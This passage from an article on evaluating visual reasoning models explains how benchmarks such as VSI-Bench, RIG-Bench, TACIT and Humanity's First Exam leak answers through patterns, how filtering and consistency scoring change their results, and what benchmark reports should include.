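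The patterns in VSI-Bench are easy to see. The answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Nearly all dishwashers are about 90 cm in their longest dimension, so a model can give their size without measuring anything. CV-Bench, a similar benchmark that uses still pictures, has questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while bookcases are never the closer object in the 42 questions that include them.

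A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test. The researchers trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7), so most of the improvement was available without the video.

To repair the benchmark, the researchers wrote filters for each type of question and removed 2,768 questions, or 54%. The trained model's blind score (without the video) fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. Some of the drop in the blind score was inevitable because the filters targeted guessable questions. The gap between the two scores is better evidence that the repair worked. It grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing 54% of the questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

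The repair is incomplete, because training still raises the blind score by 11.7 points on the remaining questions. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The researchers therefore released the filtered set as a separate test rather than a replacement.

Removing questions can also create new patterns, as in SNLI. Suppose that of 100 counting questions, 55 have the answer "2", 25 have the answer "3", and 20 have other answers. If the designer deletes every question with the answer "2", a model that always answers "3" gets 25 of the remaining 45 right, or 56%, slightly more than the 55% it could have got before by always answering "2". The paper's automatic version therefore removes questions in batches and retrains the blind model after each batch. At the same removal rate, the automatic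 version widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, less than the handmade filters did. The researchers had not retested their handmade version in this way.

The choice of questions to remove also depends on the blind model. When the researchers compared a language model's 200 most exposed questions with the 1,000 picked by a simpler statistical model, only 68 appeared in both sets. Chance would give about 39. The two models ranked the questions by slightly different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. Rewriting questions avoids some of these problems. A designer could keep the size questions but ask about ceiling lights, whose sizes vary a lot, instead of dishwashers.

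To check a picture puzzle for shortcuts, a designer could hide only the part of the input that the rule depends on. For example, the designer could show a model the start and exit of each maze but not the walls, and have it predict which cells the path passes through. If the model did well, too many of the mazes would have a nearly direct route.

### Asking for a picture instead of a choice

Multiple-choice options can reveal the answer, as they did in RAVEN. *Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with RIG-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 items from existing visual reasoning datasets. The model sees the original pictures without the options and has to draw the answer, such as the missing cell of a matrix.

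The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro), scores 64.6 out of 100. GPT-Image-1 scores 43.8, and the best open model, FLUX.2, scores 31.3. In a small pilot, three people got 92.9% of their answers right by drawing them or finding a suitable picture on the web.

Liu and colleagues write that several of the source datasets are close to their ceiling as multiple-choice tests, and that asking for a picture makes them difficult again. They don't report multiple-choice scores for the same models on the same items, so the size of the drop is unknown, but it seems to vary between the two datasets they name as nearly saturated. When it has to draw, Gemini 3 Pro Image still scores 92.1 on items from one dataset, about what people are doing with objects, but 52.5 and 69.9 on items from the other, which are visual analogies.

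The scores also include some credit for appearance:

**score = 0.15 × visual quality + 0.20 × structural alignment + 0.65 × reasoning correctness**

A well-drawn wrong answer could therefore score up to 35 points, more than FLUX.2's average. Scoring pictures by their general similarity to the reference would be even worse. A version of Wan2.2 trained on video puzzles ranked first among nine models on three such measures but scored only 21.6 on the formula above.

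The main drawback of this format is that a model can fail because it draws badly. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues compared three conditions on 200 items: the model drew the answer directly, drew it after writing out its own answer, or drew it from a verified description of the right answer. In two of the four systems, the language model Qwen3.5 worked out the answer and a separate model drew it.

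| System | Direct | Own answer in words | Verified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 59.1 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5 with Emu3.5 | 32.8 | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| Bagel | 33.6 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5 with Qwen-Image-Edit | 37.3 | 36.4 | 39.0 |

Bagel and the Emu3.5 system scored much higher when given the verified answer, so part of their difficulty was working out the answer or using it. But none of the systems scored above 64 even when given the right answer. Much of the difficulty that RIG-Bench adds to its source datasets may come from drawing.

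### Puzzles made by a program

Unlike RIG-Bench, the *TACIT Benchmark* tests whether a model can both produce and recognise solutions to the same puzzles. It has 6,000 program-generated puzzles of ten types, each in two forms. The model either draws the solution, which a program checks, or picks it from five pictures. The difference between the two scores measures how much harder it is for the model to produce a solution than to recognise one.

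In the maze puzzles, the model draws a blue path from a green circle to a red one. The checking program finds the cells the path covers and accepts any path that starts and ends in the right places, stays on open cells and has no gaps. In the multiple-choice form, each wrong picture shows a path that breaks one rule by going through a wall, having a gap, ending at the wrong exit, or jumping between two linked mazes where there is no portal.

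These near misses all look like solved mazes, so a model can't find the answer just by recognising that kind of picture. Its mistakes also help identify which rule it struggles with. If it often picks the path through the wall but never the one with a gap, the problem is probably the rule against crossing walls.

The paper reports no results for models or people, so the benefit is unmeasured. Its description of the puzzles also suggests that some of them have shortcuts:

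- In the matrix puzzles, each wrong option changes one attribute of the right one: its shape, colour, rotation or count. RAVEN's wrong options had the same design, which let a model find the answer by taking the most common value of each attribute.
- Two puzzle types have yes/no answers, such as whether two graphs are the same. The only kind of wrong option listed for them is the opposite answer. If all four wrong options show it, the right one is always the odd one out.
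- For the puzzles about whether a loop is really knotted, the program makes unknotted loops by adding twists to a circle, and knotted ones mostly from standard formulas for symmetrical knots. A model might learn to tell the two styles apart without following the string.

Requiring the model to draw its answer removes the first two shortcuts but not the third. Nobody has published a test of whether models use any of them. Training a model on the five options alone would quickly check the first two.

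The matrix puzzles would be easy to fix. If the options are a large black triangle, a large grey one, a small black one and a small grey one, each size and each colour appears twice, so counting them doesn't help. But the option that differs from the right answer in both size and colour is no longer a near miss, so removing the cue also removes some of the diagnostic value.

Exact checking can also be too strict. In two of TACIT's tasks, the picture's similarity to the reference must be at least 0.997 in one and 0.99999 in the other, where 1 is identical. A model that drew the right solid with slightly thicker lines could fail.

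A program can replace leaked puzzles with new ones, but the new puzzles will have the same patterns as the old ones. LLaVA-Video-7B learned VSI-Bench's answer patterns from questions about different rooms because the same templates had produced both sets of questions. A stronger test would use puzzles from a second program, written independently by other people to the same rules.

### Requiring the right answer every time

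*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) changes the scoring, whereas the methods described so far change the questions. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

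The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it is right on all four versions across repeated tries. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the corresponding lenient measure, which requires only one success. Kelly and colleagues interpret the difference as a lack of reliability rather than a lack of basic ability.

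How far a score falls under such a rule depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent, the earlier formula for multi-step puzzles, q^L, also applies, where L is now the number of answers that must be right.

Suppose that there are four versions and four tries at each, so a family needs 16 right answers. Here are three hypothetical models that are all right 97% of the time on a single try:

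| Kind of error | Single try | Four tries at one version | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| Fails every version in 3% of families | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Fails one version in 12% of families | 97% | 97% | 88% |

The third model behaves as if it had a shortcut. In 12% of families, it relies on a cue that works for three of the versions and fails for the fourth. Its score drops when a question is changed, but not when the same question is repeated. The first model's score drops in both cases, and the second model's drops in neither, even though it can never solve some families.

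A tester needs both the middle and final columns to identify a shortcut, because the careless model has the lowest score in the final column. In *PotARCin*, repeating one task exposed nearly as many failures as switching between tasks, which suggested that the failures were slips. If Humanity's First Exam also uses 16 answers per family, the average of 85.8% is between the values for fully independent and fully shared errors, so some families must be much harder for the models than others.

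*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 73% of the wrong answers in the exam came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many of the failures are therefore probably not due to shortcuts.

The versions also have to break the link between the cue and the correct answer. The model that always puts its X in the centre of the tic-tac-toe board would pass versions with different colours, a thicker grid or a reworded instruction whenever the centre wins. At least one version should move the winning square away from the centre. Counterfactual items are designed to make this kind of change.

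Consistency scoring takes a lot of compute for image and video generators, because each family in the example above needs 16 pictures. It also yields fewer independent results than there are questions. With 136 families, a score of 85.8% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

### What filtering leaves behind

Designers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but the remaining questions aren't typical. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries each. If all five models were right 97% of the time, and their errors were independent, a question would have a 46% chance of passing this filter (1 − 0.97^20). If they were right 99.9% of the time, it would have a 2% chance. The exam therefore contains far more of the easy questions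 that models get wrong than a random sample would. This helps in finding weaknesses, but the scores don't show how often a model fails on easy questions in general.

Filtering can also increase the share of questions with wrong official answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and its designers rejected any question that an AI model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). A question with a wrong official answer is likely to pass this filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

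Suppose people submit 10,000 questions, 200 of which have a wrong official answer. Models solve 80% of the sound questions and never give the wrong official answers. A filter that removes the questions models solve keeps 1,960 sound questions and all 200 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 9%.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. The review covered only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ elsewhere in the exam, and it didn't test whether filtering caused the errors. Still, designers should have experts check the questions again after filtering, when mistakes are most concentrated.

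### Keeping the test out of the training data

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well from memory. TACIT's release includes the solutions and the random seed, so anyone can reproduce the whole set. A tester can generate new puzzles from a secret seed to avoid testing memorized answers.

Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 questions private. According to Rojas, its evaluations also run without internet access, so a model can't look up the answers. But outsiders can't inspect the private questions for mistakes or shortcuts. Readers can see the possible shortcuts in TACIT only because its paper describes how the program makes the puzzles. Kelly and colleagues publish the other 112 questions of Humanity's First Exam, which is a reasonable compromise if those questions are representative.

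Sending private test questions to a company's model may still reveal them to the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to address the problem of trust in tests of proprietary models. In principle, such a system lets an outsider test a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. It protects the questions from leaking but doesn't improve their quality.

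### What to report

A report of benchmark results should include:

- the share of outputs that solve the task, separately from picture quality and state preservation
- success at each difficulty level, with the number of items
- the blind score, both before and after training on the other test questions
- accuracy on items where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, and how often the model gave that wrong answer
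- success on one try, on repeated tries and on all versions of an item, with the number of tries
- how the designers filtered the items, which models they used, and how many mistakes they found in the answer key afterwards
- human scores on the same items in the same format
- how often the judge or checking program agrees with people
- which items are public, and whether the model trained on puzzles from the same generator
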